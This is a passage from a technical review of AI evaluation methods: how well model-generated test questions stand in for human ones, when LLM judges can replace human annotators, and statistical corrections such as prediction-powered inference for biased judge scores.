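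That is a strong result for an English test set that cost about $5. Pombal and colleagues also had the same judge grade answers to 500 real Arena prompts, which isolates the effect of the questions. With the real prompts, the judge ordered 209 of the 231 English pairs correctly, 11 more than with the generated ones. Real prompts also did better in Chinese and Korean, though slightly worse in French. The comparison favours the real prompts somewhat, because they came from the same website as the human ranking.

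Many of the 231 pairs were probably easy to rank, because a prompt-writer doesn't have to be very good to separate models of widely different sizes. When the small Qwen2.5-3B wrote the prompts and Claude graded the answers, pairwise accuracy was still 0.77.

In Majurski and Matuszek's experiments, agreement between generated and human-written questions depended heavily on the generator. They rebuilt 12 human question sets and compared 13 models on them. Multiple-choice questions from a mixture of generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human questions, but single generators ranged from 0.25 to 0.92. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Before the comparison, an LLM had rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the source passage. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question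 naming Super Bowl 50 and its stadium. The method required this, but it made the human questions more like generated ones, so the 0.91 probably overstates the agreement with questions as people first wrote them.

Models can also score about as well on a generated test as on a natural one. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle retrieved documents that contradict each other. Their logs from Chinese companies contained only 27 natural cases, so they had an LLM create 282 more by altering facts in passages. On average, the 13 models tested recognised the conflict in 36.0% of natural cases and 32.2% of generated ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The share of responses that met every instruction was also nearly the same, at 16.0% and 15.6%.

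Miao and colleagues conclude that the generated conflicts reproduce the difficulty of the natural ones, but their evidence is weak. They treated differences of up to 20 percentage points as equivalent, so a recognition rate of 36% on natural conflicts would count as equivalent to 17% on generated ones. Their significance test also treats the models as the sample, and adding models would not show whether 27 conflicts represent those that companies encounter. One measure, the share of a response's claims that the documents supported, differed sharply, at 0.827 on natural cases and 0.684 on generated ones. The comparison also covers only average scores, so it does not show whether the two sets rank the 13 models alike.

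This substitution preserved more of the difficulty, plausibly because the users' questions were real and the LLM supplied only the contradictions.

### Do newer generators do better?

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which wrote the questions in the two most critical experiments, are now old, and newer models write far fewer faulty questions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), each model wrote 44 questions, which it and other models then tried to fault. Only 8 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions survived, compared with 37 of GPT-4o's and all 44 from each of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Because the critics were models, they could have missed mistakes they shared with the question writers, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Gill and colleagues' 72.8% is probably a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

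In *CHIMERA* (2026), two LLM judges ranked mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. This result has the same limitation as the researchers' preference for generated edits in Gill and colleagues' study. The judges assessed how the problems looked, and the comparison did not measure how often models solved them.

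*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested LLMs as graders of mathematical proofs, using human-annotated and synthetic sets from the 2025 US olympiad. The synthetic set was only modestly easier. The models' agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 higher on it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89 across models, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did markedly worse on the synthetic set. With 48 items, that exception may be noise, but it would matter to a developer choosing between DeepSeek's model and a rival.

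So better generators have largely eliminated faulty questions, at least as judged by other models, and may have narrowed the difficulty gap for technical problems. But even recent models still produce questions unlike those the public writes. Hussain and Nielbo's misleading queries came from GPT-5.2, and the Warsaw questions came from a Google product in use in 2026. Repeating the CondaQA experiment with a late-2026 model and several hundred questions instead of 59 would resolve much of the uncertainty.

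### Why difficulty and vagueness disappear

A person who asks a real question doesn't know the answer and often doesn't know the right words for it. A generator usually reads a passage, picks a fact, and writes a question that the fact answers, so the question tends to use the passage's vocabulary and to need only that passage. In van Elburg and colleagues' search experiment, a system limited to one chunk of text found relevant context about as well as the others for generated questions, but clearly less well for most sets of human questions.

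Efforts to make questions valid can make them easier still. A generated question must make sense without its passage, so the prompt tells the generator to include names, dates and other details, each of which is a clue. Majurski and Matuszek found a rough tendency for models to do better on longer generated questions. Length alone doesn't determine difficulty, however. In CondaQA, the human questions were longer than the generated ones, averaging 27 words against 18, because crowdworkers wrote elaborate hypotheticals. In Warsaw, the human questions were shorter because students wrote brief queries, often a single phrase. The generated questions in both cases were clear and moderately long, without the elaborate hypotheticals or the brevity that had made the human ones hard.

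Gill and colleagues suspect that their prompts helped make the generated questions easier. Breaking the task into small steps and checking each one raised validity, but it may also have produced questions that are easy for an LLM to work through. The crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines in different ways, which the researchers had penalized, but this variation may have been one reason their questions were difficult.

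Asking the generator for harder questions is a laborious fix. To know whether a new prompt worked, a developer needs people to check and answer the questions, then must test models on them and start again if the questions are still too easy. Gill and colleagues spent $1,744 on answers for a single round. Selecting questions that current models get wrong also tends to produce artificial ones, so the test would still be unrealistic, in a different way.

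Developers can more easily restore vagueness to model-written queries if they know what kind is missing. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) had LLMs imitate people who half remember something and can't name it. Most search methods performed about as well on these queries as on the originals. The imitations were harder only for a method that searches by meaning, which found significantly more of the right items with the original queries.

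Model-written queries that copy the most obvious feature of real ones can still mislead. Hussain and Nielbo had a model shorten its chatty questions into keyword phrases, which produced the misleading 32.9-point gap. Real users typed things like "human anatomy", which names an article. The model's phrases were more like "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", which describes the topic in several words that the right article may not contain.

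### Which comparisons can generated questions support?

Generated questions are good enough for finding large differences in general ability and for tuning settings whose effect depends little on how people phrase their questions, such as the number of passages given to an unchanged LLM. They are a poor basis for choosing between LLMs of similar quality, or between search methods that differ mainly in how they handle short or vague queries. Their scores shouldn't be used to estimate how often a system will succeed with real users, or to judge whether an improvement is large enough to justify the money or time it requires.

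Making the questions more varied helps more than adding more of them. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, adding attributes to the prompt template raised pairwise accuracy by more than 6 points, while going from 100 questions to 500 raised it by only 2.5. A developer who already has real questions can also keep them and generate the rare conditions around them, as Miao and colleagues did with contradictory documents.

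## When can a model replace human annotators and graders?

Inputs from real users are realistic, but the test still needs labels or grades. A model can label an input, for example by deciding whether a customer is writing about a missing card or a wrong address. It can also check another system's label, which requires only a yes or no instead of a choice among hundreds of categories. For longer outputs, it can score one against a rubric (a list of what earns points) or pick the better of two.

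Picking the better of two outputs is often easier than giving a score, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question for 10 systems and 4,950 for 100. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that separate scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

### Checking a support classifier

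*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (Tsymbalov, 2025) studies a company whose classifier sorts Russian-language support messages into about 250 intents, such as asking for a price. If the classifier recognises the intent, an automatic process can close the request. Otherwise a specialist handles it. The company pays annotators to check the classifier's predictions every day and uses their answers to measure its accuracy and retrain it.

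For the study, experts checked 18,000 predictions, and their answers served as the ground truth. The regular annotators and several open models then checked the same predictions. The models only had to match the experts more closely than the regular annotators did.

Each model received the customer's message, a description of the predicted intent with examples, and relevant documents written for support staff. It answered 0 or 1, and the probability it assigned to that answer served as its confidence. If the confidence fell below a threshold, the item went to a person. When the model reasoned before answering, it assigned a probability near 1 to its answer whether or not the answer was right, so the threshold was no longer useful.

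The best version averaged the probabilities of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B. It answered 65% of the items and matched the experts on 83.3% of those. On the same items, the regular annotators matched the experts 81.7% of the time, 1.6 points less than the models. The annotators' score on all items was lower, at 80.2%, so about half of the 3.1-point gap between that score and the models' 83.3% came from the models skipping harder items.

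The remaining advantage is small but useful. These figures imply that the annotators matched the experts on about 77% of the items the models skipped. If the models handle the 65% of items they didn't skip and people handle the rest, overall accuracy would be about 81.2%. This is one point better than using people alone, and it requires roughly a third of the human work.

Both the annotators and the models would have underestimated the classifier's accuracy. The experts judged about 60% of the predictions in the shared subset correct. The published error rates imply that the annotators would have estimated about 55% and the models about 56%, because both rejected more correct predictions than they accepted wrong ones.

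Tsymbalov also had people and models choose among the classifier's five most likely intents, and concluded that models could take over all of this work. The evidence for that is weaker, because the annotators could answer that several intents fitted, and did so for about 31% of messages, but the models couldn't. Annotators don't have this option in their everyday work either, so the experiment didn't test them under their normal rules.

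### From MT-Bench to JudgeBiasBench

The best-known evidence for model judges comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions published in 2023. Its creators collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. When both GPT-4 and a person named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

These figures leave out ties, which makes agreement look higher than it is. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also depended on which models had written the answers, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

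The same paper measured two weaknesses that researchers still test for. When the order of two very similar answers was reversed, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The paper also tested 23 answers padded with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 in two. A simple remedy for the order effect is to ask twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes.

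*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 such effects. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared and changed something that shouldn't matter, for example by adding a citation to the worse answer or a note that 90% of people prefer it. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. A second model checked most of the rewritten pairs to make sure the better answer was still better.

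The table gives the percentage of correct choices that flipped for four of the 18 judges.

| What changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 |
| Order of the answers | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| Citing an authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 43.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
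| Mention of the writer's race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 |
| All 12 effects | 35.2 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

The three newer judges were much more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo, though each still had weaknesses. Models fine-tuned as judges did worse than general-purpose ones, with flip rates of 24% to 42%.

For the strongest judges, the flip rate overstates the loss of accuracy, because some flips are plain inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones but also changed 291 wrong choices to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's flips were much more one-sided, with 1,087 changes from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

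A judge model's preference for long answers distorts a ranking only if some of the evaluated models write longer answers than others. Zhou and colleagues separate such preferences from ordinary mistakes, such as accepting that the square root of 36 is 7. Swapping the order of the answers can reduce a preference for the first one, but it can't fix mistakes the judge makes because it lacks knowledge.

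### The alternative annotator test

A developer can't decide whether to replace annotators from an accuracy figure such as 83% alone, because a person wouldn't score 100% either. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

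Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and a model have each marked the same 100 support chats as solved or unsolved. The test has four steps.

1. Set Ana aside. For each chat, find the share of the other two annotators who chose the model's label, and the share who chose Ana's.
2. Compare the two shares. Say the model matches Ben and Carla better on 10 chats, Ana matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 78. The model then does at least as well as Ana on 88% of chats, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 90%.
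3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's figure, because her labels cost more. With ε = 0.15, the target falls from 90% to 75%. If the model's 88% is above the target by more than chance would explain, the model wins against Ana.
4. Repeat the comparison for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several statistical tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

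In this example, the model wins against Ana only because of the allowance ε, since she matched her colleagues slightly better. The model wins if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis that ρ_model ≤ ρ_Ana − ε, where ρ_model and ρ_Ana are the percentages in step 2.

The result therefore depends heavily on ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. This makes the test most lenient where human judgement is probably most valuable. Given enough items, a model could win against an expert even if, in every hundred items, the expert matched the other experts better on 15 more than the model did. A hospital might reasonably choose a much smaller ε.

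The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The Llama and Mistral models couldn't process images, so only the other four did the image tasks. The table shows how many models passed without any examples in the prompt.

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
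| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Relationship between two associated words | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract images | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
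| Better of two MT-Bench conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

That makes 25 passes in 56 attempts. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also passed the test on summaries, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. This is surprising given the 85% agreement reported in 2023. It may be partly because this version of the data has only about two expert opinions per comparison. With one expert set aside, often only one opinion was left to match, which makes a clear win hard to establish.

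A model can also pass on a whole dataset but fail on parts of it. For skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that wants a model to annotate all of these features would have to test it on each one separately.

### A newer version of the test

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare when hundreds of crowdworkers each label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items.

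The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By default, the model may increase disagreement, or 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, and the test has to show that it stays above 0.56.

The 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The newer models did better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. But the task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha of 0.90 fell to 0.61 with the best model. Bavaresco (2025) had earlier found that results similarly depended on the task,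 using 11 models and 20 datasets.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, has independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether a pass means that the model's labels are accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a photograph is a much more clear-cut task than judging a summary.

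### When people disagree

Annotators often disagree for good reasons, and the right response depends on the reasons. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied this with yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science papers. They labelled 100 texts per paper themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same instructions to 13 models.

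On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average human alpha was 0.61, and agreement with people was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven, the human alpha was 0.28, and those models reached 0.29 to 0.44. The same texts were also hard for both people and models. On the tasks with higher agreement, when two of the researchers gave the same label, the models matched the third researcher about 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two differed.

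Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. For one task, the researchers wrote a more precise codebook, with explicit rules for what to include and exclude. Alpha among the human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. A developer who sees low agreement should therefore try rewriting the instructions before blaming the model or the annotators.

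Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when a capable model disagrees with them. That seems right for tasks like these, but the human standard was modest. The three researchers had no training on the individual tasks, and they wrote most of the instructions from short descriptions in the papers, with help from GPT-5.5. Nakamura and colleagues say that the comparison isn't with trained expert coders. It is also easier for a model to match people who often disagree with each other.

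Some texts remain ambiguous however good the instructions are. Forcing each into one category gives a precise-looking result that depends on arbitrary choices. The researchers suggest reporting a range instead. If 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 55 are clearly negative and 15 could be either, the positive share lies between 30% and 45%. Checking where several models disagree is an easy way to find texts that might be ambiguous, but people still need to check a random sample because models can agree on a wrong reading.

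In other cases, groups of people hold different views, and no wording of the instructions will make them agree. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset of conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test combined all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A developer who wants to represent the range of opinion should also be suspicious of a model that increases agreement, because it may be replacing minority views with the majority's.

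A replacement test is almost meaningless when people hardly agree with each other. The allowance in AltRA-Test grows with human disagreement, and in simulations even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Checking the judge on the material it will grade

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *RealMath-Eval* than the political science study did. They collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. They also had a range of models imitate students and write 224 solutions to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets, and four judges then scored them with the same rubrics.

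Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of the generated solutions but only 37.7% of the students' solutions. It was off by two points or more on 12.8% of the generated solutions and 28.7% of the students'. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus also did clearly worse on the students' solutions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both.

Mao and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes, though some of it may come from converting handwriting to text. Vague rubrics don't explain it, since a second person who regraded 50 of the students' solutions gave the same score in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. The generated solutions also contained mistakes, with 328 faulty passages annotated in them and 278 in the students'. Changing the surface style of the solutions did not close the gap.

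In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro's grades differed most from the experts', the most common problem was how severely to penalize an error. It often gave partial credit for reasoning that the student hadn't written. In other cases it overlooked a missing condition or misread skipped steps and unusual notation.

A school that tested this judge only on generated solutions would expect a serious grading error in about one solution in eight, but with real students it would get more than one in four. The gap between real and synthetic material was much smaller for the olympiad proofs discussed earlier, so testers can't assume its size in advance. They have to check the judge on real material, in the mix of good and bad work that it will grade.

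The contrast with the political science study is probably due in large part to how consistent the human judgments were. Experts grading the exams agreed closely, so a judge's mistakes stood out. The political science labels were much noisier, so a model could make many mistakes and still look like another human coder. Giving a text one label is also simpler than following a student's argument and deducting points at each step.

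### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge that can't solve a problem may have to grade answers mostly by how convincing they sound, but a judge that can solve it can still grade answers wrongly. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials. It failed even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. When GPT-4 had to work out its own answer before grading, failures fell to 6 of 20, though it often copied the mistake into its own working. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and then received that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 of 20.

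Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes than GPT-4, but the exam results suggest that the underlying difficulty remains. Recent models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, yet as judges they misgraded many students, even with a reference solution and a rubric. A reference solution makes it easy to spot a wrong final answer, but it helps less with deciding how much credit an incomplete argument deserves.

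If the judge can't solve the problem, a reference it writes will probably be wrong too, so the reference has to come from an expert, a program or a proof checker. If none of these is available, the judge may still be able to assess clarity or whether the answer follows the requested format, but people who can do the task need to grade whether the answer is correct. For the same reason, the annotators in a replacement test must be able to do the task. If three annotators can't recognise a flawed proof, a model can match them by making the same mistake.

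### What a pass permits

A pass is good evidence that one model, with one prompt, can do the work of one typical annotator on one kind of material. That is useful, but many developers want to do more.

A developer may want to replace a whole panel of annotators with one model. Suppose three people label each item, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A model only as accurate as one of them would therefore almost double the error rate. Real annotators share some mistakes, so the loss in accuracy would be smaller, but neither version of the test measures it. A developer who relies on majority votes should compare the model's labels with those votes on a separate sample labelled by experts.

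A judge can also pass without treating every evaluated model equally. If the sample mixes answers from ten chatbots, the judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still be too generous to one of them. Before using the judge to rank systems, the developer needs human grades for each system, especially any from the same model family as the judge. A change to the judge, the prompt or the mix of inputs is a reason to repeat the check, which usually isn't expensive at around 100 items.

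Finally, even a model that can replace the annotators can get the average score wrong. In the support company's case, the models matched the experts slightly better than the regular annotators did, but would have underestimated the classifier's accuracy by about four points. The company could find the error only because experts had labelled the same items.

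## How can a few human labels correct a model's scores?

Having experts label every item, as they did in the support company's study, would defeat the purpose of using a model. But labels for a random sample of a few hundred items give a fair estimate of the judge's average error, which the developer can subtract from the judge's average score. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and Boyeau and colleagues adapted it to comparing AI models.

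### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose a model judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies from a support assistant. Staff and the judge then both grade another 200 replies sampled at random from the same traffic.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 134 | 6 | 140 |
| Staff fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Staff passed 70% of the sample and the judge passed 79%, so the judge's pass rate is about nine points too high. The corrected pass rate is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.79) = 0.71.

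In general, let Y be the ground-truth score of a reply (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Ŷ the proxy score. With N replies that only the judge has graded and n that people have graded too, the estimate is

(average of Ŷ over the N replies) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the n replies).

Over many repeated samples, the first average would centre on E[Ŷ], the judge's pass rate in the whole population, and the second on E[Y] − E[Ŷ]. Adding the two cancels E[Ŷ] and leaves E[Y], the true pass rate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If the judge's pass rate were thirty points too high, the correction would lower it by thirty points on average.

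A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show, its variance is

Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n.

The first term is tiny because the judge graded 10,000 replies. In the second, Y − Ŷ is 0 for 170 replies, +1 for 6 and −1 for 24, so its variance is 0.142. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.027. The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 0.032. The judge helps because the difference between its grades and the staff's varies less than the staff's grades do.

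The uncorrected score's 95% confidence interval, 79.2% to 80.8%, is much narrower but probably misses the true pass rate.

### How much weight to give the judge

With a poor enough judge, this correction is worse than ignoring the judge altogether. If the judge tossed a coin for each reply, the standard error would rise to 0.048. A refinement called PPI++ limits the damage with a weight, λ:

(average of Y over the n replies) + λ × (average of Ŷ over the N replies − average of Ŷ over the n replies).

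Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human grades. The expression in the second bracket compares the same judge on two random samples, so it averages zero, and any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(Ŷ)].

For the support assistant, λ is 0.117/(1.02 × 0.166), or about 0.69. The estimate becomes 0.70 + 0.69 × (0.80 − 0.79), or about 0.707, and its standard error falls to 0.025. Reaching that precision with human grades alone would take about 325 graded replies, so the sample efficiency factor is about 1.6. For the coin-tossing judge, λ would be close to 0, and the developer would lose almost no precision by using it.

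The number of human labels saved depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge grades, which is 0.39 here. With n items graded by both humans and the judge, and N graded only by the judge, the effective number of human labels is n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/(N + n))). Better judges save more labels, but Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number needed by more than half.

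In practice, the developer estimates λ from the same labels used in the rest of the calculation, so the guarantees hold only approximately and are weakest for small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and his software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

The correction is needed even when the agreement rate is high, as it is here at 85%. Arawjo also constructed a case in which a student rewrites the prompt of an interview coach to make its feedback plainer and shorter. The judge's scores agree closely with human ones (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the judge tends to score long answers higher, so it rates the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one on a 25-point scale. After a correction based on 15 human-graded transcripts per version, the new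 version is 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5-point improvement Arawjo built into the data.

### Correcting through the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists use an older correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

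The method needs two rates from the human-labelled sample. The true positive rate is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 134/140, or 95.7%. The false positive rate is the share of bad replies that it passes, here 24/60, or 40%. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate p should be

p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ), so θ = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

With p = 0.80, the estimate is 0.40/0.557, or about 0.718, which is close to 0.707. But its standard error is about 0.040, larger than the 0.032 from human grades alone. Dividing by 0.557 magnifies every error in the estimated rates, and the false positive rate is estimated from only 60 replies. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is always less precise than even the unweighted version of prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect.

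The error-rate method still works when the share of good replies changes, because it needs only the judge's two error rates to stay constant. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled replies to come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the questions get harder and the true pass rate falls to 50%, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would now pass 67.9% of replies. Subtracting the old nine-point correction would give 59%, while the error-rate formula would give the correct 50%.

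Suppose instead that the true pass rate stays at 70%, but a new version of the assistant makes mistakes that are more convincing, so the judge passes 60% of them. The judge's pass rate rises to 85%. The old nine-point correction gives 76% and the error-rate formula gives 81%, so both are too high, and the formula is further from the true rate.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a model's error rates stay constant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, but they acknowledged that the rates might vary across the larger set.

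The formula also fails if the judge misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from a transaction assistant in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives a zero or negative defect rate, whatever the judge's error rates are. With a random human-labelled sample, prediction-powered inference would have returned the defect rate in that sample.

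A correction can move a score in the right direction and still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured an 11.3-point difference between two test conditions. The error-rate correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, closer to the 7.0 points measured by the study's main LLM rater. But its interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points because the error rates were uncertain.

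### Tests on images, proteins and chatbots

Boyeau and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on datasets where every item had a ground-truth label. They hid most of the labels, estimated the models' scores from the rest, and compared the estimates with the scores computed from all the labels. They repeated this for 250 random splits of the data.

Their first test estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proxy score was each classifier's confidence in its own answer rather than a judge's score, so an answer given with 90% confidence counted as 0.9 correct. Overconfidence would inflate a classifier's proxy score, but the correction removes that advantage. The method increased the effective number of labels by about 50% compared with using the human labels alone, and the weighted and unweighted versions did about equally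 well.

The weight mattered more in a test of seven models that predict how well mutated proteins work. Laboratory measurements served as the ground truth, and an eighth model supplied the proxy scores. The weighted version again gave about 50% more effective labels, but the unweighted version did worse than using the measurements alone. Even a mediocre proxy model gave a 10% gain with a suitable weight.

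The third test is closest to ordinary LLM evaluation. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers from 20 LLMs, and had GPT-4o mini vote on the same pairs. They estimated a strength score for each LLM with the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer B's answer to A's with probability 1/(1 + e^(a − b)), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Fitting the strengths means minimising the prediction error on the votes, so they corrected that error instead of a pass rate. This gave them 20–25% more effective labels with GPT-4o mini, and 20–35% more with other judges. The resulting rankings were also closer to the ranking from all the human votes.

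A model judge that seems useful may reduce the number of human labels needed by only a fifth. That is worthwhile if labels are expensive, but people would still have to provide most of them.

Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on newer Arena data, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals using only 41 to 49 human votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. Over 1,000 random splits, they counted how often a 90% confidence interval contained the win rate from all the human votes. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the interval from uncorrected judge scores never contained it. The weighted correction's intervals contained it close to 90% of the time for every combination and were 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate method's intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

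However, the usual formula gives intervals of about 25 points from those few human votes alone. The correction made the judges' scores safe to use, but there were too few labels and the judges were too weak for the scores to be useful.

### Certifying a failure rate

A developer may need to decide whether an assistant fails less than 35% of the time, rather than estimate its exact failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate the judge reports.

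In the support example, the judge fails 60% of the bad replies and 4.3% of the good ones. If exactly 35% of the assistant's replies were bad, which is the limit, the judge would fail 0.043 + (0.60 − 0.043) × 0.35 of all its replies, or 23.8%. These two rates are estimates, so the test requires a safety margin. To keep the chance of wrongly approving a bad assistant at about 5%, the judge must fail no more than 19.7% of the replies. It failed 20%, so the assistant narrowly misses certification.

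The assistant also fails an ordinary test on the 200 human grades, which allows at most 29.5% failures, because staff found 30%. But prediction-powered inference estimates a failure rate of 29.3%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 33.5%, so the assistant passes.

Feng and colleagues work out when their test is more powerful than human grades alone. Let *a* be the share of bad replies that the judge fails, *b* the share of good replies it fails, L the limit and R the true failure rate. For large samples, the judge helps only if

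(a − b)² > [L² × a(1 − a)/R + (1 − L)² × b(1 − b)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)].

For this judge, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.58, so the developer should have used the human grades alone or found a better judge.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, prediction-powered tests usually had more power too. Their own method has the advantage of showing which kind of judge error is causing the problem. The bound behind its guarantee contains error terms that vanish only as the samples grow, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples. The bound also uses normal approximations, which are least reliable when failures are rare.

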